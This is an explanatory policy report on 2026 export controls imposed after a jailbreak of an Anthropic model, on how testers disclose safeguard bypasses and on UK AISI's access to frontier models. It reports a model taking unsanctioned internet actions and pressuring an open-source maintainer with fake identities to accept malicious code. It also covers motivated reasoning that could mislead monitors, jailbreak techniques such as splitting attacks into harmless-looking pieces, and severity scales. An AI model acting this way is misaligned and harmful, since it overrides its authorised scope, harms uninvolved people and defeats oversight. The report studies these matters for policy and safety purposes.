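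Foreign partners in Glasswing had to wait longer to regain access to Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced on June 30 that the export controls had been lifted, it was still coordinating with the government over which of those partners could use the model again.

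## Reporting safety flaws when a report can trigger a control

The June 2026 order followed red-teaming by Amazon researchers, who found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Most flaw reports go privately to the product's maker, but this one reached senior government officials. Fortune (2026) reports that officials contacted Anthropic after a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

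At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. The order came less than a day after Amazon's first call. Anthropic said at first that it had only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

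### How serious was the bypass?

Officials called it a national-security threat. They reasoned that if researchers in the United States could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that there would have been no order if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access when officials called.

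Anthropic later reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and ran the same tasks on other models. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only let through requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which its filters block as a precaution. The company had an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without the Amazon paper.

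Anthropic sent the paper to Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. She said the company was not paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). In her June essay for Luta Security, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, and had done several steps by hand. She considered this ordinary defensive work that Anthropic could not block without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

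She also wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed", which was too strong, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time. But she was right that a fix would get in the way of harmless work.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic and Moussouris looked at what an attacker would gain from the bypass and concluded it was very little. Officials were worried about the barrier between Fable 5 and the full abilities of Mythos 5. A bypass that produces nothing new can still be a sign that the barrier is weak. This one may or may not be, depending on how far the technique could be extended. The government has published no evidence that the technique reached anything only Mythos could do.

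Severity alone probably doesn't explain the order. CNAS points out that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a bypass that UK AISI had developed within hours and extended to longer autonomous tasks within days. That finding did not lead to an order. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards before launch. Still, it suggests that who reported the flaw, to whom, and how the company responded all mattered.

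### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized the open letter to Lutnick. AI Village, a group that has run public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft it on June 14. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Moussouris, internet pioneer Paul Vixie, former NSA AI officer Vinh Nguyen, and Bruce Schneier, whose cryptography textbook Philip Karn had tried to export on a diskette.

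The signers said that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could do what had alarmed officials. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also said the order had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it. They wanted Lutnick to lift the controls and have someone re-examine the analysis behind them.

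In its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village accepted that governments may regulate AI companies but argued that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to bypasses.

Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read the Amazon paper, so although their letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought of the policy, it is weak evidence about the bypass. The letter also contains a tension, because if other models were about as good, defenders had lost less than it implied. The signers could reply that the bypass exposed only a small part of what Fable 5 could do. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept for a flaw, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

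### Who gains from a report

Suppose an outside tester finds a way to bypass a leading model's safeguards. Before June 2026, reporting it might have led to a dispute with the developer or a closed account. Now a report could also make everyone, including the tester, lose access to the model. Testers outside the United States have more reason to worry, since foreign partners waited longest to get Mythos 5 back. A tester might stay silent, or report the flaw too vaguely for anyone to act on.

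Reporting a safety flaw only to the developer no longer avoids the risk of triggering a control. Anthropic has promised to tell U.S. officials about serious bypasses, so a tester who reports one privately should expect those officials to learn of it.

The developer has a similar worry, because any outsider with early access might produce the finding that takes the model off the market. The developer can lower this risk by inviting fewer testers, choosing ones it trusts to be discreet, or adding confidentiality terms. These steps would look like normal business caution, but they would still harm independent evaluation.

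A competitor has the opposite incentive. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, warned that rules that appear arbitrary "invite gaming" and criticized the government for acting on a third party's claim without published criteria. If several models share a weakness, a company can report it in a rival's model and keep quiet about its own. Anthropic's retest suggests that this could have happened in June. But Amazon is a poor example of a rival, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. There is also no public evidence that the other companies called for commercial reasons.

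A supporter of the order could argue that the threat of an export control improves safety. Developers will repair flaws faster if they believe that ignoring a bypass may bring a control. They will also have a reason to invite more testers, so that they can find flaws before someone else calls the White House.

Anthropic's behavior partly fits this argument. It fixed the flaw quickly, announced a team to watch for bypass reports around the clock, and opened its reporting program for outside researchers on HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive reports of flaws. But it had also invited attacks before there was any threat, when it ran a public challenge in February 2025 to break Claude's safeguards. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part, and four teams won a total of $55,000.

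Developers can also respond to the threat by blocking too much. In July, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that developers of every American model were now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to keep the government from singling out their models. She did not name another developer that had adopted such safeguards.

The threat of export controls works best when developers know which flaws matter and what fixes will satisfy officials. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details. A developer that expects the same treatment may decide it is safest if outsiders don't examine its models closely.

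### Reporting after the controls ended

The new HackerOne program should be the best place to look for a change in testers' behavior, but Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports the program has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers are avoiding it.

Some testers were not intimidated. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for generative AI, said in June that it already had eleven working bypasses and would test Fable 5 again when it returned. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported on July 4 that the security researcher Vitto Rivabella had publicly claimed a new bypass. Nobody has confirmed the claim, but Rivabella made it only days after the government lifted the controls, and it did not lead to another order.

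UK AISI provided a stronger case on August 4, when it published a report that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had just disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during its own evaluations. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incidents.

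An outside tester and a developer were therefore still publishing embarrassing findings within weeks of the order. These findings differ from the Amazon report, though, because the testers had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards and so had not bypassed any. A government institute also has less to fear than a freelance researcher whose income depends on one account.

Developers have also widened some kinds of access. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) describes an August program in which one tier removes some of OpenAI's safeguards and the other provides models built for cybersecurity. In October, Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to Claude with reduced safeguards, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). This counts against the prediction that developers would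 share less. But both programs serve people who use a model to secure other software, so an evaluator who wants to attack the model's own safeguards and publish the results might not qualify.

The clearest change in disclosure practice came in November, when Anthropic cut its disclosure window for software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic presents the change as a response to AI's growing ability to find vulnerabilities. It has no obvious connection to export controls, and the policy does not cover bypasses of a model's safeguards.

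Conventional security research also continued. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. It published five, all of which now have fixes, and reported the others privately.

There is no documented case of a tester withholding a model bypass because of the June order, but the public record is a poor guide to private decisions. The missing HackerOne figures would help more than another example of a tester who reported a bypass.

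### When a safety paper is an export

The publication exclusion protects a safety paper and its prompts and data when a team posts them openly. It also covers a manuscript sent to foreign reviewers or, under the eCFR's text, to the organizers of an open conference. The June order did not change this. As worded, its main sentence required a license to transfer the models, not to describe their weaknesses.

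Export controls can apply to details that the team does not intend to publish. Careful authors may describe a bypass in general terms and withhold the working prompts and the model's most dangerous answers. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, once researchers decide to restrict part of their results, any technology or software in that part becomes subject to the EAR. If they then send a confidential appendix to a reviewer in Germany so that she can check their claims, the publication exclusion doesn't cover it, because they don't intend to publish it.

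A reckless team that posted everything would have stronger legal protection. In 2015, Grant Willcox faced the same problem with the exploits in his dissertation.

Even so, the appendix would probably not need a license. Prompts that get past a safeguard would usually be EAR99, if they count as technology at all, and the team could send them to Germany freely. That might change if the appendix explained in detail how to develop intrusion software. The team would then have to rely on the Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure or on License Exception ACE. Governments wrote the disclosure exemption for flaws in ordinary software, and no one has tested whether it also covers a discussion of an AI model's safeguards. This uncertainty matters most for a colleague in China, where ACE is much narrower.

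Delaying publication so the developer can fix the flaw should not cause trouble by itself, because the team still intends to publish and the rule on manuscripts sets no deadline. But a contract that makes the team wait until the developer considers a bypass safe to publish may have the same effect on the fundamental research exclusion as an outright veto. According to Florida International University's *Definitions and Further Information*, a sponsor imposes a publication restriction if it can hold back results "pending review" for longer than it needs to remove its proprietary data.

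### Scales for judging a bypass

The law on publication protects the paper but not access to the model it describes. To judge whether a finding might lead to the model being withdrawn, a tester would need some idea of how officials judge severity, and in June there was no agreed scale for measuring it.

CNAS proposed one on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic worked on a draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published it soon after the model returned.

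| What the assessor considers | Anthropic and partners | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that becomes possible | Capability gain beyond existing tools | How dangerous the output is, and whether people could already get it |
| Range | Number of distinct offensive tasks | One prompt, one subject area or several |
| Length of task | No separate measure | One exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task |
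| Effort | Work and skill needed to mount an attack | No separate measure |
| Spread | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | How many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| Result | A level from 0 to 4 | A basis for choosing a response, with no numerical score |

On Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), an assessor scores a bypass on four measures and adds the scores to get its level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, or "Informational".

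The gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

On this scale, the Amazon finding is CJS-0 if Anthropic's retest correctly showed that much weaker models could produce the same results. If officials had evidence of a real gain, the other measures would count too. The bypass worked on more than one vulnerability, which would raise the score, but the manual steps that Moussouris described would lower it. Discoverability is harder to judge because the technique may have been both kept confidential by a trusted reporter, which scores zero, and very easy to find, which gets the highest score.

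Anthropic thus helped write a scale that rates its own worst episode as harmless, so someone else should do the scoring. The scale can still be right, since an attacker gains little from a bypass that exposes only what other models freely provide. The draft lets assessors raise a level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but never lower it, so officials worried about a weak barrier could still have argued for a higher level.

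CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported bypass, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response, from a repair to identity checks or withdrawal. If they had done this in June, they would have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before the order instead of after it. A company would also gain less from reporting a rival, because the government would test the company's own models too.

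CNAS wants the same process to "authorize public disclosure" of bypasses, but it does not say whether this would bind outside researchers. If they had to wait for permission to publish, the process would start to resemble the encryption licensing that Judge Fletcher rejected in Bernstein's case.

Neither scale binds the Commerce Department. If the department adopted one, testers could report minor findings with little fear of triggering an order. Someone who had found a CJS-4 bypass would still have reason to hesitate, because the findings developers most need to hear about would also be the most likely to lead to an order that cuts off access to the model.

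## The UK AI Security Institute's access to American models since September 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cannot force a company to let it test a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and Britain would need new legislation to change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In June 2026 an export control cut off UK AISI's access to two models, regardless of what the developer wanted. In September UK AISI did not get to test several new American models before release, although no export control covered them.

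### What early access allowed

UK AISI usually got much more access than a researcher with an ordinary account, who first sees a model after its release, with all its safeguards on. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts Anthropic's September 2025 description of the arrangement. Government researchers received systems at several stages of development, including configurations that the public never saw, along with early safeguards, classifier data and internal security information. Anthropic said it used their findings to change its defenses.

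UK AISI published some of this work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though the Opus 4.5 version often refused to take part in the research.

In May 2026 UK AISI published test results for an updated version of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to selected partners in April and that very few people could use. The updated version completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

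### The July incident

In late July, UK AISI was testing seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

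UK AISI's own mistakes contributed. It had left internet access open without monitoring the agents' use of it live. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, which UK AISI could arrange because it was a "trusted testing partner".

On October 23 UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had behaved this way. During the incident Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The study examined whether the evidence available to the model supported the conclusion that they were characters, and whether that conclusion explained the attack.

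An agent on a long task can process only so much text at once, so it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation, and restarted the task from there in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

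After an average of about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question, since the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

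Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. The researchers found no equally bad reasons for treating the maintainer as real. They called this pattern "motivated reasoning" and warned that it could mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior.

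They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might act differently on a real network. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognize a test of their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason.

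Anthropic also analyzed the incident itself. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Ticong describes an earlier Anthropic assessment that found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The 30% and the 0.3% do not contradict each other, because the two tests measured different things. But someone who saw only the first figure would judge the newer model's safety very differently from someone who saw only the second.

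UK AISI could do this study because it had the transcripts of its own incident and could read the full reasoning of models from two competing developers. A developer can't normally read the full reasoning of a rival's model. UK AISI also doesn't sell models, though it did have its own reputation to protect. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts, and it is sharing them with METR for an independent review. An American body with the same access and the same willingness to publish could have done the study equally well.

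### The models UK AISI missed in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without submitting it to UK AISI. The *Financial Times* first reported this, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no public reason. The British government's Cabinet Office said Anthropic and the institute still worked closely together, and noted that UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

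On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment. They had released new models two days earlier, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI would not get to test those models.

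| Model | Released in 2026 | What is public about UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Not tested before release; included in the October 23 study |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Reportedly withheld before release; included in the October 23 study |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly withheld before release; not in the October 23 study |

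The White House then changed its mind. *The Telegraph* reported on October 11 that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

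Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* stories. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. Neither figure is exact, because nobody has published the date of the White House's request or the date when UK AISI first used the model. By October 23, 12 days after the *Telegraph* story, UK AISI had run Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber classifiers off and read their full reasoning. That would be a short time to run those experiments and write them up, so some access may have returned before the story.

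UK AISI therefore mostly lost the chance to test safeguards while Anthropic was still deciding what to release. Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 and stronger safeguards, went on general release on the same day, so British testers could attack those safeguards from an ordinary account. Ticong argues that a review after release can still find problems but comes too late to change the safeguards before launch. UK AISI has not publicly identified a flaw that it would have caught before launch.

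### Why the access stopped

A White House request is by far the best explanation for why the models released on September 22 were withheld from the UK AI Security Institute. Politico reported the request, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the account. The request also explains why two rival companies would withhold models from the same tester in the same week.

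It is less certain that the White House caused Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted the restriction, but the request became public more than three weeks after the release, and the *Financial Times* had described the decision as Anthropic's. Some evidence supports Butcher. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad. The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

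UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but this is not necessarily an exception to that policy. The White House asked for American agencies to go first, and they may have finished with Astra early enough to leave time for UK AISI.

The June export order is a poor direct explanation for UK AISI's access since September. Its license requirements ended on June 30, and by July 25 UK AISI was running Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had reopened that model only to approved American organizations. The policy of testing first also predates the export order. According to RUSI, the executive order that created a voluntary preview for the US government came ten days before Commerce's letter to Anthropic.

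The June order may still have affected how Anthropic responded. On June 12 the company turned down an informal request to withdraw its models, and it became subject to a license requirement the same day. That experience gave it good reason to agree the next time officials asked for something they had no clear power to demand. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because it feared another order, that was a chilling effect. But nobody at the company has given that as the reason, and OpenAI, which had never received such an order, reportedly withheld its models too.

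The July incident might also have made Anthropic reluctant to give UK AISI access. UK AISI had disclosed the incident only four weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, and Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. That could have delayed British cyber tests of the new model. But Anthropic kept working with UK AISI on the investigation, and OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra even though GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved in the same incident. The incident also does little to explain why OpenAI held back its next two models.

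The companies had a choice, since the request was not a legal order. But Anthropic's announcement and the later return of access suggest that the company was following the US government's wishes more than avoiding an awkward tester. Outside testers had no order to challenge, as was also the case with the staggered release of GPT-5.6 in June.

### The argument for testing in the United States first

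The administration said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the models reached foreign partners. This is a serious concern if a new model can find flaws that its predecessors missed, especially after the reports in June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems. A tester running such a model without safeguards might find those flaws before the agencies had fixed them.

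The July incident strengthens this argument, although no official is reported to have used it. A trusted ally had turned off a model's cyber filters and connected the model to the open internet. The ally's security team noticed the attack on real people only when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. American agencies could make the same mistakes, and Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents of its own, but each additional organization that runs a model this way adds some risk.

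Withholding models from Britain does not prevent their theft from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that the developers' security is too weak to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Butcher quotes him in the article that reports the White House's reversal.

Whether UK AISI can test a model before launch depends on how long the American review takes and whether the company waits for the British one. If US agencies finish a week before launch and UK AISI gets that week, both can find flaws while there is time to fix them. If the company launches as soon as the American review ends, UK AISI cannot test the model beforehand. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared a more permanent arrangement in which Washington alone would review frontier models.

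### Could American testers fill the gap?

CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, can probably do much of the same technical work. But the public learned the result of CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic's brief description. UK AISI published much more about the July incident, including how often each model attacked and why the researchers doubted some of their own figures.

CAISI sometimes publishes its evaluations, such as one in September 2025 of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It may be less free to publish what it finds in an unreleased American model, because its mandate now centers on national security. RUSI notes that there is no public account of what the government's preview of new models involves. Foreign governments and their experts have to wait until the preview is over.

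The outside auditors might not test models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them and to form internal safety teams by December 31. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Butcher describes as self-regulation. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

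An audit of internal controls could show whether a company follows its own procedures for testing and release. But it might not involve running the model, and it could miss a problem like the one in July, when Mythos 5 answered a direct question correctly and attacked anyway. As of early December, it was unclear whether the auditors would publish their findings or whether foreign experts could take part. Auditors who want their contracts renewed may also be reluctant to embarrass the companies that hire them.

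Private evaluators are a closer substitute for UK AISI's testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names several that tested the models before release. METR examined how far the models could speed up AI research, and three companies attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and could not get anything an attacker could turn into a weapon. Fable 5.1 therefore still received outside testing in UK AISI's absence.

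However, these results reached the public through Anthropic's own document. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one case the model had found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows, and that in the other ten the testers had split an attack into pieces that looked harmless. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model. Anthropic may well be right, but it decided how to describe an outside tester's findings about its own product.

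METR's position is the closest to UK AISI's. It tests models and reviews incidents, and it is due to examine what went wrong in UK AISI's own evaluation. But METR also relies on developers to give it access, and it has no government minister to lobby the White House if they withdraw that access.

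## Exemptions and safeguards proposed for evaluators and researchers

The June 2026 order applied equally to a British government tester, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and an anonymous customer abroad. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed several ways for the government to control a model without shutting out all three. Some proposals would exempt particular people or kinds of work from a license requirement, and others would make it harder for officials to impose a control without good reason.

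### A license exception for evaluation

Six months before the order, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) proposed an exception for the information that tests produce. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a toxin such as ricin, the explanation may be controlled technology. Showing it to a foreign colleague in the same office may then be a deemed export.

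Whether sharing technical information with a foreign colleague requires a license depends on the subject and the colleague's nationality. Under the Export Administration Regulations, certain biological technology can go without a license to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and they require authorization for almost any foreigner, including British and Canadian citizens. Permission can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A developer can delay the release, use only American testers, or risk a penalty.

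In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is the best evidence Bloomfield and colleagues offer, though they do not name a developer that dropped a foreign tester because of export controls. The submission is more credible than companies' usual complaints about regulation because the request was narrow and OpenAI runs such tests.

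The proposed exception would have one part under the EAR and one under the ITAR. The agencies would approve an organization once, and it could then share test results and work on fixes with foreign specialists without applying each time. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting this to people from low-risk countries and requiring staff screening, record-keeping and regular audits. They also want faster license decisions with guaranteed response times, but don't specify how many days.

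Americans who test models also need guidance from BIS. The EAR forbid Americans to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about breaking that rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not apply to good-faith testing, but BIS had not explicitly addressed the question when they wrote.

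Their exception would not have helped foreign testers in June, because it covers only results and the order controlled use of the models. A broader version would have to cover using a controlled model for evaluation. Commerce would also have to honor it in company-specific letters, or the next letter could override it. License Exception ACE, which lets people share intrusion tools with most foreign recipients, suggests that BIS could write such a rule.

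An exemption for evaluators could be abused because anyone can claim to be one. A foreign intelligence service could set up a testing company, and a test designed to find a model's most dangerous answers is also a good way to collect them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, questioned public models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category, even though the testers did not try to get around any safeguards. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

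That result supports arguments both for and against an exception. Testers using a model with reduced safeguards could presumably collect more, but if ordinary customers can already get such answers, a small number of audited evaluators add little to the danger. The argument for an exception is weaker when the model is unreleased.

Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the existing rules. A developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to a foreigner, so it has a reason to test for such disclosures before release. An exception limited to testing would preserve that incentive.

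### Vetting people instead of excluding nationalities

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that the administration had discussed barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June executive order because industry objected.

The article recommends "technology control plans", which are written procedures that set who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used them for decades. Under the version proposed for AI developers, screening would become stricter as access increased. Most employees would only have their legal status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related evaluations would have their foreign ties reviewed. The few who could move model weights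 or disable safeguards would face checks like those for a security clearance.

The review of foreign ties would borrow from an ITAR rule under which nationality alone does not disqualify someone. Screeners look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. This is fairer than excluding everyone with a particular passport, but a Chinese doctoral student who visits her parents every summer would meet the travel and contact criteria without having done anything suspicious. The review could therefore exclude many of the same people as a nationality test, and it would take longer.

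The government has offered to help companies vet personnel. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days to protect advanced AI from theft and distillation. Their help could include "assisting with personnel vetting."

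Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information from a counterintelligence assessment and send the company only a recommendation. This could solve a practical problem in California, where most leading American developers have their headquarters. If an employer there hires an outside investigator to report on someone, state law requires it to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let the person request a copy of the report. Companies are reluctant to show a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Under the suggested arrangement, however, the researcher might never learn why the recommendation was negative or have a chance to correct a mistake. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court.

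Vetting also doesn't replace a license where Commerce requires one. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and that person must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The EAR let citizens of partner countries receive some technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, and the ITAR have a policy of denying them licenses. The article therefore accepts that developers may have to exclude Chinese employees from some tests designed to produce weapons information, though not from working with the models in general.

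Outside researchers would gain less than employees. The memorandum's vetting provision mentions companies, and a freelancer has no employer to run a control plan to protect the model. A university can write one, but if it accepts limits on team members' citizenship, the project may lose the fundamental research exclusion, which could bring the team's unpublished results under export control.

### Licensing weights as if they were speech

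Requiring a license to publish open weights would raise a constitutional question that vetting does not. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued against treating weights as speech because people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on Bernstein's case, which they read as denying protection to object code. But Judge Fletcher expressed no view on object code, and her opinion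 is no longer precedent, so the case supports their argument less than they suggest.

An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a restriction that goes no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's answers do not fit well with the idea of one person communicating with another, since a chatbot can name a favorite Beatle whom everyone at its developer would reject. But it does not claim that weights and answers fall wholly outside the First Amendment.

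Interpretability researchers can argue more strongly that weights are speech when they publish their own than when they study existing ones. They learn a great deal from existing weights, but they study them much as a biologist studies a cell, and nobody wrote the numbers to communicate anything to them. If a team fine-tunes a model until it misbehaves and posts the weights so that others can check its paper, those weights are part of the evidence for a scientific argument.

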